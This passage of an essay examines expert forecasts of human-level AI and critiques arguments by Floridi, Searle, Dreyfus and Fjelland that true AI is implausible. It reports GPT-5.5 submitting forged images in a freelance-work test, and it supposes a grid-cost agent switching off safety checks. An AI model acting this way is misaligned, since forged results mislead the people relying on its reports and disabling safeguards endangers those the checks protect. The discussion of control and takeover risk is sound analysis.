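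Forecasts of how long a task AI can handle followed a similar course. The research group METR measures a model's "80 percent time horizon", the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes 80 percent of the time. When LEAP's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was an hour and a half. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos. In under three weeks, the record had risen by more than four fifths of the increase that experts expected over eight months. Progress was more gradual than this suggests, because the record rises only when METR tests a new model. Even so, the forecast could be right only if progress almost stopped for the rest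 of the year.

People who expect general AI soon made rather better forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of 421 people, mostly early in their careers, to AI Digest's survey. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030.

| Measure | Level when they forecast | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
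| SWE-bench Verified: faults in real software | 55%, or 72% with o3 | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2%, or 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who consider technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

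The respondents were nearly exact on two of the five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They did worse on events outside the laboratory, expecting public concern to grow far more than it did and underestimating revenue by almost half. An outdated starting figure explains only part of the revenue error. Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct figure and the fastest growth they commonly assumed, respondents would have forecast about $19 billion.

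They also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, which it later did. Many had argued that AI would not devise truly new threats, but a model could also meet the standard for a higher rating by giving substantial help to people with basic training.

### The Millennium Prize problems

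In 2025, LEAP's experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each, and only one had been solved when the experts answered. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports a median estimate of 60 percent. The most optimistic quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent or more, and the most pessimistic quarter at 30 percent or less.

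About a year later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), an internal AI system produced the proof, which shows that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time.

Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code,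 two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent programs had checked the logic.

A common way to score a probability forecast is to square the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50 percent gives a score of 0.25. On this question, a forecast of 81 percent scores 0.04, the median forecast of 60 percent scores 0.16, and a forecast of 30 percent scores 0.49.

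One event can't prove the pessimists reasoned badly, because things with a 30 percent chance happen three times in ten. The timing is harder to excuse, because the median expert had given the event only a 10 percent chance of happening by 2027 and a 20 percent chance by 2030.

Insiders were surprised too. OpenAI started its model on all six remaining Millennium Prize problems on 1 September, a week before it announced the Navier-Stokes solution. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown: "We didn't expect it to solve any." Company staff may have reasons to exaggerate, but here they underestimated their own system.

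The result also depends on how strictly the milestone is worded. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays a description of Alpöge's work as months of repeated, expert-guided effort with Claude. That clearly counts as substantial assistance, which is all LEAP required, but it would not satisfy Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Seventeen forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 for meeting that stricter standard. The Navier–Stokes proof is a better candidate, but a peer-reviewed journal would have to publish it too.

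### What errors towards caution imply

Correcting the survey dates for these errors would assume that experts are as late about HLMI as they were about mathematics. If their HLMI forecast is also about a decade too late, 2047 should become 2037.

That inference is too quick, because the errors come from a narrow range of activities. A computer can check a proof or run a program, so developers can train models on millions of attempts and know which ones succeeded. Nobody can check a negotiation or a repaired roof as easily. Epoch AI makes a related point about RE-Bench, whose research problems give quick, clear feedback, unlike real AI research, which involves millions of lines of code. AI Impacts defines HLMI as covering every task, so its date depends on the last tasks that machines learn to do. A breakthrough in number theory shows only that AI managed one task much earlier than expected.

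The forecast errors are also not independent. When OpenAI announced its o3 model, the record on FrontierMath jumped from 2 to 24 percent and the record on SWE-bench Verified from 55 to 72 percent. A single advance like this can make many forecasts look too cautious, so counting each one as a separate failure would exaggerate the bias.

Forecasters often doubt that a milestone means much. LEAP asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy, and the superforecasters gave an earlier median date (2028) than the experts (2030). Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) explains that many superforecasters expected an early win for reasons unrelated to skill. Many of the questions concern weather, sport and finance, where AI benefits from more data, and because new systems are tested every two weeks, one may eventually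 win by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in playing down their defeat, but its objections are specific and anyone can check them.

The errors count against the suspicion that AI experts habitually exaggerate progress, at least for abilities that a test can measure. They also remove one reason for dating HLMI late, the belief that AI would need decades to do research mathematics. If AI can do original work in mathematics, it may also speed up the research that the remaining tasks depend on. The early dates in the surveys are therefore more credible than they were in 2023, but the errors don't show how much earlier the middle date should be.

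### Why disagreement is itself a result

AI experts do not seem to share a working method like the one that lets astronomers in different countries agree to the second about the next eclipse. When AI experts were asked the same question about Millennium Prize problems, the top tenth put the chance by 2040 at 95 percent or more and the bottom tenth at 10 percent or less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that differing definitions explain only part of such disagreement. People with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

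Formal models that calculate a date for human-level or transformative AI from explicit assumptions give widely different dates. Among those Grace and colleagues list, one that estimates the necessary computing power by comparison with living brains gives a median of 2052. One based on copying a human brain in software gives 2064, two others give dates after 2100, and one that counts the insights still needed gives a date after 3000.

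Disagreement on this scale is evidence that no reliable forecasting method exists yet, and a larger survey would not supply one. Averaging the answers of 2,778 people largely cancels out the errors they make independently, but any error they all share remains in the average, however many people are surveyed.

Because the experts disagree, someone who relies on them should spread her expectations over many decades, as they collectively do, rather than plan around the middle year. Their disagreement does not favour a late date over an early one. RAND's review recommends treating the forecasts as scenarios. It notes that defence planners prepare for a plausible and serious attack without first agreeing on its probability.

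LEAP plans to continue until 2028, and its questions about the next year or two will show which panelists forecast best. But their accuracy on these questions may not show whose date for general AI to trust. In Epoch AI's review, people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. People can predict the next test score equally well and still disagree about how much it matters.

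## Floridi's argument that true AI is possible but implausible

Floridi's main objection to worrying about general AI does not depend on how accurate forecasters have been. He thinks computer science gives no reason to expect that true AI, a machine that really thinks and understands, will ever arrive. He made this case in 2015 and 2016, and most fully in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (Floridi, 2022).

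### The two churches

Floridi describes the debate about true AI as a quarrel between two churches. The "Singularitarians" believe that artificial superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, that it could well dominate humanity, and that people alive today have a duty to prevent it or make sure it is benign. He calls this a faith because believers don't specify what superintelligence will be like or when it will come, so no evidence could refute their claims.

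That charge fits some of his opponents better than others. Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and asked respondents to date its arrival at different levels of probability. A respondent who gave it a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2075 will look badly wrong if it hasn't.

The "AItheists" think that true AI cannot exist. They argue that AI systems are just computers, and that computers are just Turing machines, Alan Turing's mathematical model of what a computer can calculate. They say a Turing machine only rearranges symbols according to rules, without understanding what the symbols mean, so it cannot think, know anything or be conscious. AItheists conclude that AI does not exist and therefore cannot cause any problems. Floridi gives the philosopher John Searle as an example of an AItheist.

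Floridi accepts much of this. In 2016 he wrote that a Turing machine has no understanding, consciousness or intuitions, and less intelligence than a mouse. But he calls true AI implausible, while the AItheists call it impossible, and he rejects their view that computers are mere gadgets. He thinks digital technology is transforming friendship, privacy, law, war and how people see themselves. In his account, Copernicus, Darwin and Freud each removed humanity from a central position, and after Turing people are no longer the only agents who can handle information well. Searle reviewed Floridi's book on this "fourth revolution" in 2014 and thought he believed in true AI, which Floridi dismissed as nonsense.

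In *Should we be afraid of AI?* Floridi places good philosophy in the "boring middle" between the two churches. He also dismisses their question as empty, citing Turing's remark that "Can machines think?" is "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Yet he answers it himself by writing that machines are not intelligent. If the question has no clear meaning, "no" is as doubtful an answer as "yes". His position is easier to defend if he means only that machines lack the kind of understanding that people have.

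### From logical possibility to implausibility

Floridi's argument against the Singularitarians has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The fact that true AI is logically possible is not a reason to act.
2. A reason to act would require something in present or foreseeable computer science that makes true AI plausible.
3. Computer science contains nothing of the kind.
4. So true AI deserves no concern.

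Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. A married bachelor is logically impossible. It is logically possible that a relative you have never heard of has just died and left you $10 million, but that is no reason to start spending the money. Floridi borrows another example from the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who imagined someone claiming that a china teapot too small for any telescope to detect orbits the sun between Earth and Mars. No one could disprove the claim, but it would be absurd to insist that people therefore take it seriously.

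Floridi accepts that superintelligence would be disastrous if it appeared. Hawking said that it "could" end the human race, and Floridi thinks even "could" is too weak. He compares superintelligence to the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse to argue that a frightening scenario is no cause for fear until someone shows that it might happen.

The second premise depends on a difference between two senses of "could". Geology and a long record of earthquakes support the claim that an earthquake could happen in Japan, while the claim that you could be the first immortal human is merely not contradictory. Floridi puts superintelligence in the same category as immortality until someone finds evidence in computer science that it is "even remotely plausible". When a colleague told him that people used to think flying was impossible, he answered that the same reasoning would support belief in anything,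 including immortality.

He supports the third premise by arguing that nobody knows how to begin engineering true AI, partly because scientists understand so little about how the brain and human intelligence work. He also does not accept that better performance brings true AI closer. He writes that smart technologies have the intelligence of an abacus, which is zero, and that adding zeros to zero always gives zero. He compares such improvement to climbing a tree, an image he credits to Hubert Dreyfus. Reaching the top of the tree is not the first step towards the moon, because the journey ends there.

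Some Singularitarians appeal instead to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Floridi replies that transistor counts measure computing power, not intelligence, and that exponential growth rarely lasts. He quotes a joke from *The Economist*, which noted that the average turkey had grown from 13.2 pounds in 1929 to over 30 pounds, and calculated that at that rate turkeys would be as big as people in 150 years and bigger than the planet within 6,000.

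Real growth often follows a logistic curve, which is nearly exponential at first and then flattens out below a ceiling. Its formula is

*x*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + *e*^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀))),

where *L* is the ceiling, *k* sets the speed of growth and *t*₀ is the moment at which *x* reaches half of *L*. Early measurements reveal very little about the ceiling. Suppose two quantities both start at 1 and at first roughly double every year, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000. After three years the first has reached about 7.5 and the second about 7.9. So Floridi is right that a rising curve does not guarantee superintelligence. By the same reasoning, the fact that growth must level off somewhere doesn't show that it will do so below human ability.

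Floridi is disappointed by experts who say "not yet" or "not for a long time" about true AI. If a Terminator were merely a distant prospect, he writes, we should panic immediately. His own answer is "not now, not never", by which he evidently means never. He compares true AI to a calculation that would take longer than the life of the universe, which involves no contradiction but is not going to happen. His case therefore depends entirely on true AI being implausible. If he is wrong about that, his remark about panic supports the case for starting work early.

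### Agency without intelligence

Floridi explains how machines with no intelligence can beat people at chess by arguing that success at a task no longer requires intelligence. A dishwasher and a person can both produce clean plates, but that doesn't mean the dishwasher works as a person does. In the same way, he thinks, AI has separated the ability to act successfully from the need to understand anything.

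Floridi calls AI a new form of agency. A sea wave changes a beach but cannot learn to change it differently. An AI system can improve its behaviour by learning from results, which puts it somewhere between a wave and a person.

In his account, such agents succeed largely because people adapt the world to them. Carmakers, for example, design the factory around the robots, so that every part arrives in the right place at the right angle. Floridi calls this "enveloping", and he thinks that sensors, databases and online services now do the same for much of ordinary life. A navigation program can find the fastest way to the office without understanding what a street is, because people have recorded the streets as data.

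Games are the extreme case, since their rules are complete and nobody disputes who has won. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, started with only the rules of Go and became better than any human by playing against itself. In a passage quoted by Downes, Floridi predicts that developers will extend this method to complex problems by "ludifying" tasks, or turning them into something like games, inside enveloped environments.

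AI's recent success in mathematics fits Floridi's account well. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is in Lean, where, much as in a board game, the rules are fixed and a computer checks the result. The account thus offers a reason why AI might reach the top of mathematics while still failing at many freelance projects.

Conversation is harder to explain in this way, because people can talk about anything. Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, argued that large language models such as ChatGPT use statistics to do what people do by understanding meaning. He has compared the difference to two ways of doing a jigsaw. A person looks at the picture and puts the blue pieces together as sky. A machine could turn the pieces face down and join them by shape alone, and an onlooker who saw only the finished puzzle might think it had recognized the sky. Floridi, Schismenos and Perperidis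 (2025) returned to the distinction between solving a puzzle and understanding it.

Floridi acknowledged that language models have some abilities. He asked ChatGPT for a summary of Dante's *Divine Comedy* in 50 words and judged the result too long and wrong about the genre, but better than a mediocre student's. He also rejected the popular comparison with parrots, because language models recombine their material in new ways rather than just repeating it. He argued that they understand nothing, and reported as evidence that ChatGPT could not name the only daughter of Laura's mother, though he added that such errors tend to disappear soon after someone points them out. In the same paper, he concluded that these models do not think or reason and are "not a step towards any sci-fi AI".

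He has kept to this view as the technology has improved. The Spanish edition of his latest book is titled *Esto no es inteligencia* ("This is not intelligence") (Floridi, 2026). In the lecture abstract *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent* (Moritz College of Law), he proposes that people stop debating whether AI "really" thinks and ask what kind of agents these systems are. *Luciano Floridi* (Fontevecchia, 2026) quotes his advice that people should adopt AI intelligently and critically rather than try to halt it.

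By November 2026 an AI system had solved a Millennium Prize problem. In Italpress' *IA, Floridi “Le paure vere sono chi controlla cosa, i dati* (2026), Floridi concedes that there is a "good fear" of AI, because it is an extremely powerful tool. He says the real fears concern who controls what, data and the environment. He remains as critical of the Singularitarians as before. In an interview published in December, Instituto Humanitas Unisinos' *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação* (2026), he describes the theory of an AI apocalypse as a mixture of disinformation, propaganda, vested interests and greed.

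### Whether large stakes can justify acting on a small chance

People often prepare for disasters they consider very unlikely. The Netherlands designed its most important sea defences for a storm that its engineers expect about once in 10,000 years. If superintelligence had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected loss would be eight million lives. Someone who reasons this way will think Floridi asks too much by demanding that a risk be plausible before anyone acts on it.

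Floridi could reply that the calculation works as well for imaginary dangers. Anyone can describe a catastrophe, give it a one-in-a-thousand chance and request funding. He mocks the "better safe than sorry" argument by recommending that its supporters always carry a wooden stake in case they meet a vampire. The Dutch engineers worked from records of past storms, but nothing supports the one-in-a-thousand figure above.

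This is a good reply to anyone who argues from stakes alone. It shows that a small probability needs some evidence behind it, but not that the evidence must make the event plausible in the everyday sense. A storm that comes once in 10,000 years is not plausible next winter, but dikes against it are still worth building. Floridi gives no number for true AI, and "utterly implausible" could mean anything from one chance in a hundred to one in a trillion, which would justify very different policies.

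Bostrom thinks declining to give a number is a mistake. Simeone (2022), in *Unknown Future, Repeated Present*, quotes him saying that refusing to make probabilistic predictions would not remove the uncertainty but "just hide it from view". She compares the two philosophers as storytellers and concludes that logical possibility is enough for Bostrom, while Floridi requires plausibility. This makes Bostrom's position look weaker than it is, because someone who assigns probabilities can put Russell's teapot at practically zero and superintelligence much higher.

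The surveys give some reason to rank them so differently. Hardly any of the experts Müller and Bostrom surveyed said that the probability of HLMI would never reach 50%, and astronomers would not answer that way about the teapot. Floridi distrusts expert predictions, and the respondents were judging what machines will do, not whether they will understand what they do. But their answers are at least some evidence that capable machines will be built.

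### Whether ignorance about the mind makes true AI implausible

Engineers have often built things before anyone could explain them. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics. Farmers bred larger animals for thousands of years without knowing about genes. Scientists barely understand intelligence, but that does not show that nobody can produce it.

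Modern AI strengthens this objection because developers don't write most of a system's abilities into it. They choose a training task, and the system adjusts itself until it does the task well. No programmer taught AlphaZero its strategies. The language models in Floridi's 2023 paper first learned to predict text and turned out to be able to write software too. In a speech published by the University of Oxford (2026), the speaker said that people no longer have to settle what AI is before they build it, and called this a "tear in the fabric of reality". Researchers now have "a kind of intelligent system" and want to know what its intelligence consists in.

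Some of Floridi's examples of AI failure no longer hold, for the same reason. In 2016 he reported that a judge had told a chatbot that a car couldn't fit in a parking space "because it was too small", then asked which of the two was too small. The program, the best in that year's competition, replied that it was not a walking encyclopaedia. Today's chatbots answer such questions easily, though nobody has given them a rule about cars and parking spaces.

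Floridi's best reply is that all these surprises concern performance. Newcomen could check whether his engine pumped water, but there is no comparable test for whether a machine understands. A longer list of tasks therefore shows only that agency can succeed without intelligence in more areas than people had thought.

But this arithmetic would also rule out intelligent brains, since no single neuron understands anything. Evidently, parts with no intelligence can form an intelligent whole if they are arranged in the right way. Floridi could answer that computers are made of the wrong kind of parts, and he writes that nobody seems able to explain how a conscious, intelligent being might emerge from a Turing machine. But nobody can explain how one emerges from neurons either, as his own remarks about the brain imply.

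Brains prove that intelligence can arise from matter, and some people infer that engineers could make it too. Floridi has replied that nature also made the solar system, which astronomers understand quite well but nobody could build. He is right that humans cannot always make what nature makes. But nobody can build a solar system because of its enormous mass, whereas a human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts. Floridi has not said what would put intelligence similarly out of reach.

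Other writers deny that AI's present level of intelligence is zero. In his interview with Gardels, *Why AI Is A Philosophical Rupture*, Rees argues that AI learns from experience, understands logically and forms abstractions, though not quite as people do. He compares denying that this is "really" intelligence to a pelican insisting that only pelicans really fly. Floridi's answer, in his 2022 article, is that if someone defines thinking as processing data quickly and effectively, then "we are having a linguistic debate".

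He may be right, but then the word "intelligence" doesn't support his argument either. If a machine can do everything Rees lists, calling that "agency" doesn't change what the machine might do next.

The most serious problem with the third premise is that ignorance supports uncertainty, not confidence. Someone who has no idea how a lock works should not bet on opening it today, but she should not declare that it will never open either. Floridi says that people understand very little about intelligence, which justifies his qualification, "to the best of our knowledge", much better than his conclusion that the answer is never.

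### Whether a machine must understand in order to be dangerous

Even if all of these objections fail and true AI never arrives, superhuman machines may still deserve concern, because most of the harms people fear depend on what a machine does. Good's intelligence explosion requires a machine that excels at designing machines. If AlphaZero could master Go without understanding it, a successor might master chip design in the same way.

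A company might tell an AI agent to cut the cost of running a power grid. If the agent finds that switching off the safety checks saves money, it needs only enough skill to switch them off. Its lack of understanding adds to the danger, because it does not know what the checks are for.

Stuart Russell, among the best-known researchers to warn about losing control of AI, defines AI much as Floridi does. *Russell and Floridi on Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, a PhilTech Talks abstract, points out that both define it in terms of agency. That makes it hard to see their disagreement about risk as one about whether machines have minds.

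Floridi would probably call the power-grid failure a case of human misuse, since people chose the goal and connected the agent to the grid. His slogan is that the problem is not HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but "Humanity At Large". That classification settles who is to blame, which matters for law and ethics, but it does not make the accident less likely. Engineers trying to prevent it would have to do much the same work however they described it.

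He could also say that an agent without a mind wants nothing and so has no reason to seize power. In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, the philosopher Shea (2026) develops a more careful version of this idea. He argues that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, do have purposes, but that people impose them from outside, whereas living things have their own. He adds that AI systems could develop their own purposes and that there are already "tiny hints" of this.

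A machine whose only purposes come from people would not rebel like the machines in films, but it could still pursue its instructions in ways its users would hate. When GPT-5.5 submitted forged images of a 3D model in a test of freelance work, it was carrying out a task people had set. The images were misleading even if, as Floridi's view implies, GPT-5.5 did not understand what a forgery is.

A better defence in Floridi's account is that agents without understanding are brittle. They do well in environments that people have prepared and fail badly elsewhere. He imagines a fire alarm going off during a game of chess between a person and a computer. The person leaves the building, and the computer keeps playing until it burns. A machine that fails so badly outside its speciality could hardly take over the world.

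This point is strong when applied to a chess computer but weaker when applied to the AI agents of 2026, which can move between programming, research and office work. It is also hard to reconcile with the other half of Floridi's account, in which people are enveloping more and more of the world. Banks, power grids, laboratories and armies already run largely on software. If AI succeeds wherever the world suits it, it could do serious damage in more places every year, even without any progress towards true AI.

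Even if Floridi's argument shows that nobody should fear a machine with a mind, it gives almost no reason to dismiss the fear of a very capable machine without one. Floridi comes close to admitting this when he describes a "good fear" of an extremely powerful tool, although he worries about the people who control the tool, not about the tool escaping their control.

### Floridi's bet and the Turing test

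In 2022 Floridi proposed using the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their written answers, to check whether AI is getting any closer to true AI. He compared it to a driving test. Someone who fails is not a safe driver, but someone who passes may still be unsafe. Likewise, passing the Turing test is necessary but not sufficient for a form of intelligence. He called the test "a really, very low bar" and wrote that no AI had ever cleared it.

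Floridi had been willing to bet a plate of aubergine, which he hates and would have had to eat if he lost, that no program would win the Loebner Prize's gold medal by 2018. He noted that the competition had only given consolation prizes to the least bad entries, which still used tricks from the 1960s. Having served as a judge, he also complained that some judges wasted their turn on uninformative questions such as "Do you like ice cream?"

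Three years after Floridi's 2022 article, Jones and Bergen (2025) reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that two machines had passed. They ran two preregistered, randomized, controlled experiments with separate groups of participants. Each interrogator chatted with a human and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the human. Jones and Bergen prompted GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 to adopt a humanlike persona, and included GPT-4o and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, for comparison.

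| System | How often interrogators took it for the human | Compared with an even split |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% | Significantly above |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 56% | No significant difference |
| ELIZA | 23% | Significantly below |
| GPT-4o | 21% | Significantly below |

If interrogators had been unable to tell a machine from a human, they would have picked the machine as the human about half the time. LLaMa came closest to that rate. With GPT-4.5, interrogators evidently noticed a difference between it and the real people but took that difference as a sign that the machine was human.

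The result also meets proposed numerical standards. Turing predicted in 1950 that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Interrogators identified GPT-4.5 correctly 27 percent of the time and LLaMa 44 percent. Floridi gave a stricter version in 2016, in which a machine passes if the judge cannot tell the difference 70 percent of the time. If a wrong choice counts as failing to tell the difference, GPT-4.5 passes this version but LLaMa does not.

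This does not commit Floridi to calling GPT-4.5 intelligent, because he never claimed that passing the Turing test was sufficient for intelligence, just as someone can pass a driving test and still be an unsafe driver. He also won his bet, which ran only to 2018.

The experiment takes away one of Floridi's arguments. As long as every machine failed a test he considered necessary for intelligence, he could point to that failure and needed no further argument. Now he has to rely on his other claims, that machines handle the form of language but not its meaning and that no one can explain how a mind might arise from a Turing machine. A five-minute chat cannot confirm or refute either claim.

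His view that the field was getting nowhere is also no longer tenable. Floridi himself chose the test as a way to check whether AI was getting closer. He wrote in 2016 that there had been no progress on it, and in 2022 that all programs kept failing in the same way. In 2025, GPT-4.5 won 73 percent of the time, while ELIZA, the program those old tricks came from, won 23 percent. By his measure, AI got much closer in those three years.

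Floridi could fairly respond that the test turned out to be a poor measure. ELIZA did slightly better than GPT-4o, a far more capable system, so the interrogators must have been judging style as well as ability. This supports his old complaint about the judges. However, it also suggests that passing the test is not necessary for intelligence, because a machine can fail by not sounding like a person. The failures he cited before 2022 would then be weaker evidence than he thought.

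If the Turing test is too crude, Floridi needs another test that a machine without understanding should fail. He has said that he would change his mind if something in computer science made superintelligence even remotely plausible. But if no performance can count as evidence of intelligence, it is unclear what could change his mind. His confidence that machines still have no intelligence would then be as hard to refute as the faith he attributes to the Singularitarians.

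## Other arguments that machines will not reach general intelligence

Floridi accepts that true AI is possible but argues that no one has a reason to expect it. Several other critics argue for stronger conclusions, based on incompatible views of the mind. Some deny that thinking is computation, while others accept that it is but argue that engineers still could not reproduce it.

### First steps and dead ends

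Floridi's image of the tree and the moon goes back to a line about a monkey, which *Dreyfus on the "Fringe"* traces to *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 2007). Dreyfus, who refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, returned to the point in 2012 under a name he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the "first step fallacy". Anyone who calls an early success a first step has already assumed that more steps of the same kind lead to the goal. His argument runs roughly as follows:

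1. Early success is evidence of final success only if the same methods can reach the goal.
2. AI researchers have had early successes with methods that later stalled.
3. Nobody has shown that the methods now in use can reach general intelligence.
4. So their successes are no reason to expect it.

Dreyfus blamed the failures of AI in the 1960s on the attempt to write human knowledge down as features and rules. According to *Dreyfus on the "Fringe"*, he said as early as 1965 that nothing could be done "directly" towards machines with human-like intelligence, and advised researchers to combine the strengths of people and computers instead.

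It is hard to tell at the time whether a method is a first step or a dead end. In March 1926 the American engineer Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket, which rose 41 feet. A monkey can climb higher than that, but only to the top of the tree. Goddard's rocket was an early step towards the moon because a rocket carries its own fuel and oxygen and works in empty space, so a bigger one can go further. It therefore helps to ask what a method depends on and whether that will run out.

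Programs built from hand-written rules depended on experts who could state the rules, and each new subject needed new rules. Language models are more general, because training on text gives one system some ability in law, programming and mathematics. But they depend on human writing and on tasks whose results a computer can check, and either might run out before the models reach general intelligence.

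If Dreyfus is right, rising test scores do not prove that general AI is coming, but this does not show that it won't come.

### Symbols without meaning

John Searle's essay "What Your Computer Can't Know" appeared in *The New York Review of Books* in October 2014 as a joint review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Floridi's book on the fourth revolution. It draws on a thought experiment that Searle had published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and by matching the shapes of the characters against his rules he produces answers so good that they take him for a native speaker. He understands none of it. Searle thinks a computer is in the same position, and the reasoning that leads from there to his view of superintelligence has five steps:

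1. A program only rearranges symbols according to their shape.
2. Rearranging symbols by shape is not enough for understanding what they mean.
3. So a computer understands nothing merely because it runs a program.
4. Something that understands nothing has no motives.
5. So a superintelligent computer would have no motive to harm people, and people need not fear it.

Searle also distinguishes facts that hold whatever anyone thinks from facts that depend on an observer. COVE's *John R. Searle, "What Your Computer Can't Know" (2014)* gives his example of a machine that adds 2 and 2 and prints 4. He argues that the output counts as an answer only because somebody reads it as one, so the machine on its own does not even compute, whereas he holds that a person's consciousness needs no observer.

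The best-known reply to the Chinese room is that the man is only part of a larger system, which might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook, do everything in his head, and still not understand a word of Chinese. Philosophers still disagree about this. Searle held that an artificial system with the same causal powers as a brain could think, but that running a program would not give it those powers.

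The fifth step doesn't follow even if the first four are correct. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, quotes Searle's conclusion that such machines have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" and so are not a real danger. Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, summarizes him as saying that computers endanger people only through human misuse, as fires and nuclear reactions do. Those comparisons count against Searle, because fires and nuclear reactions have no motivation and can still cause harm that nobody intended. A forest fire can escape the control of the person who lit it, and the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a safety test.

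The point about observers has the same weakness. If an aircraft's autopilot miscalculates the altitude, the aircraft descends whether or not anyone interprets the numbers.

The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes Searle's assurance about computers "intentionally setting out on their own to destroy us", which depends mostly on the word "intentionally". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, replied in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) that the review identifies real ambiguities about subjectivity and mind but barely addresses Bostrom's ideas. MIRI has a stake in the dispute, but it is right on this point, because Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance. If Searle's argument about meaning is sound, it rules out true AI in Floridi's sense for any machine that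 only runs programs, but it does not rule out high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) under either definition.

### A body and a life in the world

Dreyfus's other main argument was that much human knowledge is tacit, meaning that people cannot state it. Fjelland (2020), in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, revives this argument with an example from the philosopher Michael Polanyi. To avoid falling to the left, a cyclist steers left, along a curve that depends on the angle of the bicycle and the square of its speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this, and learning the formula would not help anyone ride.

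Programmers cannot write down rules that nobody can state, but a neural network can work without written rules. Fjelland concedes that Google DeepMind's AlphaGo handled tacit knowledge when it beat a leading Go player in 2016, since experts often judge a Go position by its "good shape" without being able to explain further. But he argues that Go belongs to an idealized, mathematical world, while people live in a material and social one.

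Fjelland's main example of what computers lack is knowledge of causes. A correlation between two things does not show which causes the other. A person can find out by changing one and watching the other, but Fjelland thinks computers cannot do this because they are not in the world. He describes a program that distinguished huskies from wolves with 90 percent accuracy. Its developers found that it relied on the snow in most of the wolf pictures. He concludes that computers cannot pass what Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie call the "mini-Turing test", which requires a machine to answer causal questions as easily as a three-year-old can.

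One of Fjelland's own examples suggests a way around this obstacle. Researchers could not ethically have made people smoke for decades to see how many developed lung cancer, so they compared the histories of people with and without the disease. Most people who know that smoking causes cancer learned it from somebody else, and a machine trained on text can draw on other people's experiments in the same way. AI agents also now run their own simple experiments when they change a line of code and check whether the fault disappears.

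Fjelland's claim about understanding other people is harder to answer. He retells a story by Theodore Roszak about a skilled psychiatrist whose patients have nightmares and believe that people are watching them and will hurt them. They all get worse despite his treatment. The office turns out to be in Buchenwald, and the patients are prisoners. Their situation explains their terror in a way that brain chemistry could not. A chatbot could also take that situation into account if someone described it. Fjelland would say that it still could not put itself in a prisoner's place, though he admits that few people can do so fully.

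He concludes that general AI is impossible in principle, but his argument supports a weaker claim. He says computers will not acquire human-like intelligence *as long as* they do not grow up, belong to a culture and act in the world. That would rule out general intelligence in a machine that had only processed data, but not in a robot that learns by acting. Claude Fable 5.2 has already controlled robots that solved a puzzle cube and opened a bottle.

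### Systems that mathematics cannot model

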